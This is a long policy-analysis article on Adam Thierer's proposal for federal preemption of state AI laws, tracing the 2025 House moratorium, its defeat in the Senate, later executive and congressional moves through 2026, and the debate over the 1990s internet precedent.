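# Adam Thierer's case for federal preemption of state AI laws, and his critics

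## Thierer, preemption and the fight in Congress since 2024

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst and a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. In 2024 he proposed that Congress bar states from writing their own regulations for artificial intelligence (AI), permanently or at least for a fixed period. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states have passed their own laws on subjects ranging from deepfakes to the safety of the most capable models. Congress has argued since 2024 over whether to let those laws stand.

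Thierer came to AI from internet policy. He directed telecommunications studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and led the Progress & Freedom Foundation, which worked on digital policy. He then spent more than a decade at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, before joining R Street in 2022. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) is named after the principle behind most of his later work: the law should allow new technology by default and restrict it only for demonstrated harm. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* sets the bar for restriction at a concrete and near-term threat. Otherwise, experiments go ahead and targeted laws deal with particular abuses. Under the opposite approach, precaution, developers must satisfy a regulator before they sell a product. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025)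 called the European version of precaution "regulate-first" and the American tradition "try-first".

Thierer published several papers on AI in the spring of 2023. Thierer (2023) predicted that AI would bring the biggest technology policy fight of a lifetime. The post was about a widely discussed proposal that laboratories pause the development of advanced AI for six months, which he opposed. A year later he proposed a pause on AI regulation.

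### Preemption and moratoriums

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail when the two conflict. There are three kinds. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute what the states may not do. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, one of Thierer's examples, forbids states to enact or enforce laws on the prices, routes or services of air carriers. In field preemption, courts infer from the reach of federal regulation, rather than from an explicit ban, that Congress meant to keep a whole subject, such as the safety of nuclear power plants, for itself. Conflict preemption is narrower and displaces a state law only if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

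Congress also decides whether a federal standard is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Where the text is unclear, courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to take away the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare, though lawyers dispute whether that presumption applies to express preemption.

A moratorium is a time-limited ban on making or enforcing certain laws. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, explains that preemption replaces state statutes with federal ones, while a moratorium temporarily suspends state authority and requires no federal standard. The two overlap in law. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), Thierer and his frequent co-author Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, classify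 the ten-year ban that the House passed in 2025 as express preemption because its text forbade states to enforce certain laws.

Thierer would accept either comprehensive preemption or a moratorium. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, his April 2025 comments to a House working group, Thierer (2025) wrote that Congress would ideally begin with comprehensive preemption. He doubted that its members could agree on what a national framework should contain. He therefore proposed a "learning period", his name for a moratorium during which lawmakers study a technology before regulating it.

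### The argument in five premises

The fullest short statement of the case is the testimony that Thierer gave to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee in May 2025. Together with his other papers, it yields five premises:

1. AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts in the charge of Congress.
2. A patchwork of differing state laws is costly for companies that sell across the country, and costliest for small ones.
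3. Restraint by lawmakers in the 1990s made the American internet industry a world leader, and the same restraint would work for AI.
4. Existing law, including the law on fraud, discrimination and defective products, already covers the harms that AI can do.
5. A pause lets lawmakers learn which problems need new rules before they write any.

Thierer's premises about commerce and the patchwork of state laws would support any uniform national law, even a strict one. His case for a pause with no new federal rules also depends on his premises about the internet, existing law and learning. He considers the pause urgent because of competition with China, arguing that a country that fragments its own market will struggle to stay ahead.

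### From a think-tank paper to the House bill

Thierer published his proposal on the R Street Institute's website on 29 May 2024. Twelve days earlier Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had signed the first comprehensive state law on AI. Polis openly expressed misgivings, warned that a patchwork of such laws would deter competition, and asked Congress to preempt them. A California bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, was moving through the legislature; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that autumn. Thierer wanted a pause that would bind federal agencies as well as states. He cited as models the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from burdening the young commercial human spaceflight industry. If a national framework proved impossible, he wrote, the states should agree among themselves on light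 rules, perhaps through multistate compacts.

Congress did little with the idea for a year. In the spring of 2025, with Republicans in control of both chambers, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked for comments on state AI laws, and Thierer responded. On a podcast that spring from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he asked whether the federal government would assert any authority over a technology that was plainly national and global.

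One Sunday night in May, the committee released the text of a ten-year moratorium as part of a plan to upgrade the Commerce Department's computer systems. According to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer said he had floated the idea but written none of the language, which he praised as "an ambitious approach". The committee approved the provision on 14 May. A week later Thierer told its members that American developers could be squeezed between European rules and the mandates of states such as California, and he endorsed the moratorium. By then he could also cite Polis as a supporter. On 22 May the House passed the provision as part of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package.

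RealClearMarkets' *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI* (2025) found that the provision drew little attention in the House debate. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she would have voted against the whole bill if she had known about the provision. Opposition outside Congress organised quickly, and more than 140 organisations, including universities and labour unions, signed an open letter. Tech Policy Press summarised the letter as warning that the ban would let AI companies cause untold harm without consequences.

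### The Senate and the 99–1 vote

The House had put the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation with 51 votes instead of the 60 that most contested bills need to overcome a filibuster. However, the Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no effect on the federal budget, or only an incidental one. The National Conference of State Legislatures objected that the moratorium's main effect was to limit state authority. Supporters replied that the provision belonged to a programme with $500 million of spending and that a uniform national market would raise tax revenue.

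Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. His first plan, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, would have shut states that regulated AI out of a $42 billion federal broadband fund. A revision confined the penalty to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, but the Center for American Progress concluded that the revised text probably still put the whole broadband programme at risk. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, ruled that a narrower version could stay in the bill, as News From The States reported. Thierer thought the link to broadband "probably makes it more palatable under the Byrd rule", according to R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*. He called reconciliation the realistic route, if not the preferable one, and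 hoped Congress would follow it with a federal framework.

The remaining obstacle was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, who feared that the ban would undo state protections for children and creative artists. She had planned an amendment to remove it. On 29 June she and Cruz instead agreed on a five-year moratorium, with exemptions for state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity, which let people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. Axios (2025) quoted her saying she was pleased that the new text would spare laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

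Most of the trouble came from the compromise's final condition, which barred exempt laws from placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, opponents argued that this standard was vague enough for technology companies to challenge nearly every consumer protection or privacy law in court. Thierer saw the opposite danger, predicting in R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that states would find creative ways to regulate AI under the cover of general laws. He still backed the deal and called its five-year pause a good start.

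The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn withdrew from it and sided with the Democrats late on Monday 30 June, during the Senate's long session of votes on amendments, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. At about 4:30 the next morning, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Blackburn, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins that struck the moratorium from the bill. The tally and sponsors come from *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had campaigned to remove the moratorium.

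The 99 to 1 vote to strike the provision overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to strike it once the deal had collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The Center for American Progress, which opposes a moratorium and had every reason to claim a mandate, attributed the proposal's failure not to near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws but to the contortions needed to satisfy the reconciliation rules, and to vague language that reached further than Cruz's office publicly admitted. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), a post from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, on the other side of the argument, agreed about the contortions and complained that the text that reached the Senate "was not a moratorium at all".

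Blackburn objected to preempting state laws without federal laws to replace them. She said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed preemptive federal laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework.

The opposition was unusually broad. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes a coalition that stretched from Greene to Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat. But the vote does not show how many senators would reject a better-drafted statute that included federal protections. Supporters of preemption faced a higher threshold outside reconciliation, where any bill would need 60 votes.

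### The defence bill and the executive order

Thierer wrote that the moratorium's defeat would weaken the country against its adversaries. In his September testimony he proposed that Congress either try the moratorium again or permanently preempt particular kinds of state law. Cruz promised to bring the proposal back. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes nearly every year. President Donald Trump added his support the next day, in a post that attacked overregulation by the states. A draft executive order with the same aim then leaked. According to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), the outcry, which included Republican state leaders, delayed the order for a few weeks. Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

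Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some remaining broadband money from states that had them. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to work towards federal standards or policy statements that might override state rules, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

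An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes, so a president can displace a state law only where a statute already gives him or a federal agency that power. Every state AI law therefore remained in force when Trump signed his order. His lawyers can ask a court to strike one down, for instance because it burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but the law remains in force unless the court agrees. The government can attach conditions to grants only if the statute authorizing the grants allows them.

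EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since that month. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to the headline of Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is right about presidents but too sweeping as a general rule about agencies, since a valid federal regulation can preempt state law when Congress has delegated the authority. It is an open question whether Congress ever delegated such authority over AI.

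An order can still discourage a legislature that fears a lawsuit or the loss of a grant, but it cannot give companies the settled national rule that Thierer wants. He had told the House in September that Congress should not wait for the courts to decide which state laws were unconstitutional, and the order left many of those decisions to the courts.

### The position in December 2026

Congress worked on draft legislation in 2026. The White House published a legislative framework in March. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month the press also reported a possible deal in which technology firms would support a package of online safety bills in return for some preemption.

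The rumoured package included the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn had named as a condition a year earlier. Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow rejected the trade in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). They argued that the safety bills would violate the First Amendment, and that the country might get "Swiss cheese" preemption, with existing state regulations intact and new federal mandates on top. Thierer had accepted a shorter moratorium with more exemptions in 2025, but that deal added no federal rules. The 2026 bargain would have required him to accept new regulation of the kind he opposes on principle, in exchange for uncertain relief from state regulation.

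None of this produced a federal statute. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Meanwhile, states kept legislating. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

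The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. The bills now under consideration would regulate AI developers without preempting state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them: the revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft whose sponsors include one Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. All three would set minimum federal rules and keep stronger state laws in force. Hashim and his co-authors call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan is one example, having put her name to a three-year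 preemption six months earlier.

Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. A strict federal law therefore needs his signature or many Republican votes, while a Democratic majority would have to bring the kind of preemption bill he favours to the floor. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees this balance as an opening for a light-touch compromise.

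Thierer is less hopeful. In *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (R Street Institute, 4 November 2026), he predicted that a Democratic Congress would put more effort into investigations and subpoenas than into working with the White House, and would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law. He expects the states to add more rules on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, start regulating robotics, and attach more conditions to data centre permits. He thinks the heaviest costs will fall on small application developers and open-source AI.

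## What the learning period would block and what it would leave

Thierer has put forward three versions of his proposal. The 2025 House moratorium took up his idea but would have displaced far more state law than he first suggested. The 2026 federal texts are narrower.

### Three versions of the proposal

In the version the R Street Institute published in May 2024, Thierer asked Congress to block any new general-purpose regulator for AI, new licensing schemes, "open-ended algorithmic liability", and confusing state and local rules that interfere with a national market. The pause would also bind federal agencies, which would have to review whether their existing rules already covered or overregulated AI. States would keep some areas of traditional authority, including education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer admitted that preemption would be difficult because AI touches almost every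 field. He did not define "confusing" or "open-ended", and a court could not apply the text as it stands.

Thierer was more specific in his April 2025 comments to the House, writing that a moratorium would, at a minimum, stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before, which Thierer thought would have governed developers far outside the state. He also wanted Congress to consider a pause on "AI discrimination" laws such as the Colorado AI Act, which requires companies that build or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discriminatory results and carry out impact assessments. He objected that such laws demand paperwork in advance on the mistaken assumption that AI is inherently biased, and that states define key terms such as "high-risk" differently.

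After the moratorium failed, Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, proposed a permanent alternative. Congress would end state authority over frontier models and the laboratories that build them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee them instead, with more authority and money if Congress chose. On discrimination, Congress would bar states from requiring audits or impact assessments, which are ex ante rules that a company must meet before anyone uses its product. States could still punish harm ex post, after it happened, under generally applicable laws, which apply whether or not AI is involved. A standing working group under NIST and CAISI would handle the remaining disputes, for instance by agreeing on common definitions for state child-safety laws. States would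 keep control over AI in policing, schools and elections.

This scheme leaves more room for federal regulation than the 2024 pause did. Thierer accepted that Congress might add light rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability. He trusted federal officials with frontier safety because they have technical expertise and classified intelligence that state officials lack.

Thierer gave no length for the pause in any of these texts. He called it "time-limited" in April 2025, then endorsed the House's ten years in May and the Senate's five in June. His two models give little reason to expect that a pause would end on time. Congress made the Internet Tax Freedom Act permanent in 2016, and its 2004 limits on spaceflight regulation run until 2028.

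### The House moratorium

The House text was much closer to a usable statute. The *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* quotes its operative sentence, which barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban covered existing laws, whereas Thierer had written mostly about new ones. It applied only to states and localities, so Congress and federal agencies could still regulate AI.

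The definitions were broad. Frazier and Thierer set out that an automated decision system included any process derived from AI, statistical modelling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making". Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, thought this would cover a city's data-based rules for deciding which buildings to inspect first.

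Several exceptions narrowed the ban. States could enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI, and could charge reasonable, cost-based fees. They could also regulate an AI system's design, data handling or liability if comparable non-AI systems faced the same requirements. Frazier and Thierer explain that a general privacy law would therefore survive, but an amendment that required impact assessments only from companies using AI might not. The ban also exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty, according to Hogan Lovells' *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement*. The House Rules Committee added that exemption late, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House passes 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. In IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a committee spokesperson linked the change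 to the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

The drafters never defined "regulating". One defender, in Tech Policy Press' *Expert perspectives on 10-year moratorium on enforcement of US state AI laws*, thought the test was simply whether a law singles out AI. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, read the term more broadly and warned that the ban might also void New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for children and part of Texas's privacy law. Critics disagreed about laws on state agencies. Goodman expected the ban to stop Texas from requiring its own agencies to disclose their use of AI, while Haykel thought that laws on state agencies in California and New Hampshire would probably survive because they did not appear to regulate interstate commerce.

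Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, called Thierer's original idea "relatively modest". The House version, she wrote, might reach criminal sentencing, insurance premiums and school choice, areas he had acknowledged as the states' own. The journalist Gideon Lichfield agreed in Tech Policy Press that the House text was much broader, and wrote that Thierer's proposal addressed only rules on AI developers. The proposal was broader than that. The 2024 text targeted confusing state rules of any kind, and the Colorado law that Thierer wanted to pause covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it. But the House did drop his exemptions for traditional state subjects and his restraint on federal regulators. Thierer still endorsed the House text, presenting it to the subcommittee in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* as the learning period he had been asking for, without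 mentioning either omission.

### Five state laws under the three plans

Haykel rated how likely the House text was to void particular state laws. The House column below uses his ratings for the first four laws. For election deepfakes, the rating is for a Wisconsin disclosure rule. The entry for Utah's law is based on the exemption for criminal penalties. The entries for Thierer's plans apply his wording to each law.

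| State law | Thierer's pause, 2024 | House moratorium, 2025 | Thierer's permanent scheme, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (safety duties for frontier models; vetoed) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked; NIST and CAISI take over |
| Colorado AI Act (reasonable care and impact assessments) | Unclear: Thierer criticised it, but the pause was on new rules and Polis had already signed it | Likely blocked | Impact assessments blocked; unclear for the duty of care |
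| Ban on election deepfakes | Unclear: Thierer did not list elections among the states' subjects | Unclear: a court might hold that the ban regulates AI's output and not AI itself; criminal penalties survive | Probably kept, since elections stay with the states |
| Illinois HB 3773 (no discriminatory use of AI in employment; notice to employees) | Unclear: it concerns discrimination, which existing law covers, but singles out AI | Likely blocked | Unclear: it governs use and requires no audit, but singles out AI |
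| Utah's criminal law on AI-generated child abuse images | Probably kept, as law enforcement | Kept, since criminal penalties are exempt | Probably kept, since it punishes a harmful use |

The Illinois law is the hardest case for Thierer's distinction between developing AI and using it. It governs how employers use AI, and Thierer would let states regulate use. But he expects them to do so through general laws, and the Illinois law singles out AI.

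### Whether existing law covers the harms

When critics say a moratorium would leave consumers unprotected, Thierer points to existing remedies, including unfair and deceptive practices law, civil rights law, product recalls, liability for defective products, and the common law, which judges develop case by case. He cites a 2023 declaration by the heads of four federal agencies that their powers extended to automated systems. He also cites the Massachusetts attorney general, who advised in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Frazier has cited similar lists from the attorneys general of California and New Jersey.

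These statements establish that AI is not exempt from existing law, but old laws may still fit new harms badly. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* gives two examples. Competitors who feed private data into a shared pricing algorithm can coordinate at a speed and scale that antitrust law was not built to handle. Offering emotional support is lawful, but a chatbot that imitates a therapist can make its users dependent on it or manipulate them. Legislators in 38 states have evidently found gaps too, since they have passed nearly 100 measures.

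Just Security also accuses AI companies of opposing new laws in legislatures on the ground that general law is enough, while arguing in court that general law does not reach their products. Plaintiffs in suits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots rely on negligence and product liability, both of which fall within Thierer's list. The developers reply that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. If judges accept those defences, the laws on the list offer less protection than Thierer supposes.

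Several states also sued OpenAI in 2026. If they win under general consumer protection law, that would be good evidence for Thierer's case, but a win that depended on an AI-specific statute would support his critics.

Lichfield, who takes a middle position, doubts that Illinois needed a special ban on racial discrimination by hiring software, since such discrimination was already illegal, but thinks nobody can predict every harm that AI will make possible. Thierer's premise is more convincing for familiar wrongs such as fraud and discrimination than for the catastrophic accidents that frontier-model laws address, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Thierer's 2025 scheme would at least assign that problem to CAISI, while the House moratorium assigned it to nobody.

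### Whether a pause would help lawmakers learn

Thierer wants a pause partly to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and partly to let lawmakers learn. Lichfield thinks lawmakers would learn more if fifty states legislated at once. He would accept a narrow moratorium on laws that constrain developers, but would let states legislate as they like on the use of AI. He compares laws on use to speed limits, which make driving safer without restricting what carmakers build.

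Thierer replies that the states cannot serve as laboratories when one or two large states set the rule for everybody. A company that sells nationwide has to meet the strictest standard, so no other state can test a lighter one. This is a good argument about frontier models, which developers build once and sell everywhere. It is much weaker when applied to a Wisconsin rule on campaign advertisements, which does not stop another state from trying something else.

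Goodman doubts that Congress would use the time. She considers three years a plausible learning period but ten years "virtually forever in AI time", and writes that "a dysfunctional Congress is not a motivated learner". She thinks a short pause in well-defined areas might make sense if the federal government were about to act. According to the law firm DLA Piper, even Obernolte, who defended the moratorium in committee, hoped it would not need to last the full ten years.

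Events since then favour the critics. Congress has still passed no comprehensive law, and its members have learned from the states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the frontier-model provisions in Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft closely track legislation in California, New York and Illinois. If the House moratorium had become law, those states could not have enforced such rules, and the two sponsors would have had much less to draw on.

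### The constitutional objection

Goodman also doubts that Congress has the power to impose a bare moratorium. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and businesses, but that the Tenth Amendment does not let it "commandeer" a state by dictating what its legislature may or may not enact. Goodman sees the same fault in the House moratorium, because Congress had set no substantive rules for AI companies and was simply ordering the states to stop.

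The best answer comes from *Murphy* itself, where the Court explained that a valid preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must regulate private parties, not states. The Court looked at a statute's effect rather than its wording. The Airline Deregulation Act reads like an order to the states, but the Court treated it as valid because it gives airlines a federal right to do business free of certain state rules. The betting law gave nobody a federal right to take bets. Defenders of an AI moratorium can argue that it resembles the airline law because it would let companies develop and sell AI free of state rules that single it out.

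This answer does not cover everything the House text may have reached. A right for private companies cannot justify stopping a state from making rules about its own agencies. Goodman also asks what is interstate about AI teaching products that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools, although the Supreme Court has long let Congress regulate local business that, taken together, affects the national market. Congress could remove much of the doubt by writing the companies' right into the statute and exempting state government. Thierer's 2025 scheme is easier to defend because federal bodies would oversee the private companies that build frontier models.

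### The federal texts of 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the proposal, states could not regulate AI development, penalise developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and child sexual abuse material. They would also keep zoning power over AI infrastructure and rules for their own use of AI. The administration opposed creating any new federal rulemaking body for AI.

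Just Security objects that "undue burden" has no settled meaning in preemption law. The phrase comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily relative to their local benefits. Under the White House version, Just Security argues, judges would measure the burden on AI instead of on commerce, and would have no benefits to weigh against it. A judge might decide that "undue" implies some weighing, but the administration did not specify any. Thierer was more careful in September 2025, when he referred to burdens on interstate commerce and argued that the costs of state frontier rules would outweigh their local benefits.

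The phrase "generally applicable" is hardly clearer. Some states require employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. Such a law enforces an old rule against discrimination but mentions AI in its text, and the White House did not explain which of these features determines whether the law is generally applicable.

Thierer welcomed the framework on 20 March as "a sensible basis for AI governance". In the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, he wrote that Congress need not preempt every state AI law. He expected preemption to apply mainly to large frontier laboratories and their models, and thought many other state policies would remain, some with "light guardrails". This position is close to his 2025 scheme and much narrower than the House text he had endorsed.

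Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state law even more narrowly. They published it on 4 June with the support of two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). For three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. They could still enforce general laws and laws on what happens after deployment, including how companies offer AI products and how people use them. In return, the draft would impose federal duties that the House moratorium lacked. The Future of Privacy Forum lists public safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, audits by licensed independent organisations, and fines of up to $1 million per violation.

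The line between development and deployment is already in dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the distinction fails because the core safety work, such as fixing a biased model, happens during development. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that a state might regulate how companies offer a chatbot to the public but have trouble defending a rule that required them to train it differently. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) reports that the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft as a basis for discussion. The AI company Anthropic wanted any ambiguity about preemption resolved in the states' favour.

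This draft comes closer than any other federal text so far to the minimum Thierer proposed in April 2025, which was a temporary bar on state regulation of the most capable models. But it would replace the states' rules with federal ones, including a licensing system for auditors, and Thierer intended the learning period to hold off new federal mandates too.

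## Whether 1990s internet policy is a precedent for AI

Thierer wants lawmakers to hold back on AI because he believes that holding back worked for the internet. His argument has three premises:

1. In the 1990s, Congress and the Clinton administration restrained regulation of the internet.
2. That restraint made American companies dominant in digital technology.
3. AI resembles the early internet in the ways that mattered.

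Thierer concludes that Congress should apply the restraint of 1990s internet policy to AI. In his September 2025 testimony, he wrote that digital technology had been "born free" and that the United States would not lead in it today if fifty "State Computer Bureaus" had licensed interstate computing.

A moratorium would restrain state legislatures, so a precedent for it has to be a case where Congress restrained states. Thierer cites five main precedents from internet and space policy, but only three of them restrained states.

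### What the five precedents did

In July 1997, the Clinton White House published the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a policy statement. Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser, led the work. Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, quotes its five principles: the private sector should lead; governments should avoid undue restrictions on online commerce; where governments have to step in, the law should be simple and predictable; old rules for telephones and broadcasting might not fit the internet; and the legal framework should be consistent across jurisdictions. The policy still gave government some tasks, including protecting privacy, preventing fraud and ensuring competition. As a White House document, it could not override any state law.

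The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode state law mainly to open the telephone business to competition. Blair Levin, then chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the bargain in *Beyond Preemption*, a conversation with Thierer published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Regional telephone companies could offer long-distance and video service if they opened their local networks to competitors. Federal officials feared that states would protect those companies, which were large local employers with political influence. Section 253 of the Act therefore overrode state and local rules that kept any company from offering telecommunications services.

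The Act also led to 110 federal rulemakings, and Thierer agrees that it was not the massive deregulation people remember. The Act told regulators to refrain from regulating in certain cases, but Thierer also conceded in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* that the FCC "mostly ignores" this. He thinks moratoriums have worked better.

Section 230, part of the same Act, protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post and overrides state laws that conflict with that protection. Thierer calls it the basis for the explosion of online commerce. He also calls its survival an accident, because the Supreme Court struck down the online indecency rules that Congress had passed alongside it.

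The Internet Tax Freedom Act (ITFA) of 1998 is the closest match to a learning period. It initially barred, for three years, new state taxes on internet access and any taxes that singled out online commerce or taxed the same sale twice. It let states that already taxed access continue, and it set up a national commission to study what to do next. The House moratorium had no equivalent of either provision.

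The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 is a fair precedent for restraining federal agencies, but not for barring state legislation. It limited the Federal Aviation Administration's power to write safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft, unless a flight had caused, or nearly caused, death or serious injury. It took no powers from the states, and federal launch law lets them set stricter requirements that are consistent with its own. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium for AI*, wrote accurately that the 2004 law held back "federal regulators". Seven weeks later, endorsing a moratorium that would bind only the states, Thierer told the House that it had held back "regulators". The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* also uses the space law to defend a pause on state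 rules.

No 1990s statute stopped the states from regulating the internet in general. Thierer recalls a bill from 1997 and 1998 that would have declared a hands-off policy, and he wishes Congress had stated one explicitly. The states mostly stayed out of internet policy by choice; in Thierer's words, they "weren't even in the car". The decade is therefore a precedent for preempting a defined kind of state law, such as an access tax, but not for barring states from regulating a whole technology.

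### How much regulation the early internet had

Congress and the states did pass some internet laws in those years. The spending law that contained the ITFA also contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. Washington State outlawed deceptive commercial e-mail in 1998.

State laws multiplied in the following decade. At the September hearing where Thierer testified, Richards (2025) listed several of them in *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*. California required companies to disclose data breaches in 2002 and to publish privacy policies in 2003. Illinois restricted the collection of facial scans and other biometric data in 2008, and later stopped employers from demanding workers' social media passwords. Facebook agreed to a $650 million settlement in a case under the biometric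 law, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018, which the Brennan Center cites as an example of state leadership. If Congress had banned state internet regulation for ten years in 1998, the ban would have blocked California's 2002 and 2003 laws.

Richards credits state law with creating the trust that online business needs. He told the House that without it, Americans would still be afraid to give out their credit card details online. He did not prove this, and federal law had capped cardholders' losses from fraud since the 1970s. But his list shows that American technology companies kept growing while states regulated them.

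Federal regulators also intervened in the internet's favor. In the 1990s most people connected through a telephone line, and the local telephone companies wanted to charge internet providers for access to it. The FCC refused to allow this, helped by a campaign that Levin says sent 400,000 e-mails to Congress. Providers could then sell unlimited use at a flat price. "We didn't regulate it, but we regulated on behalf of it," Levin said. He also says that federal rules gave satellite television companies access to channels owned by cable companies, and that the new competition pushed cable companies into broadband.

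Thierer replies that the best results came in the fields that the 1996 Act left alone, such as computing. The two accounts are compatible, since internet companies were mostly unregulated while the networks they depended on were regulated. If Levin is right, though, a pause on AI rules would copy only half of the 1990s policy, because it would do nothing about established companies that control what newcomers need.

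### Whether restraint made American companies dominant

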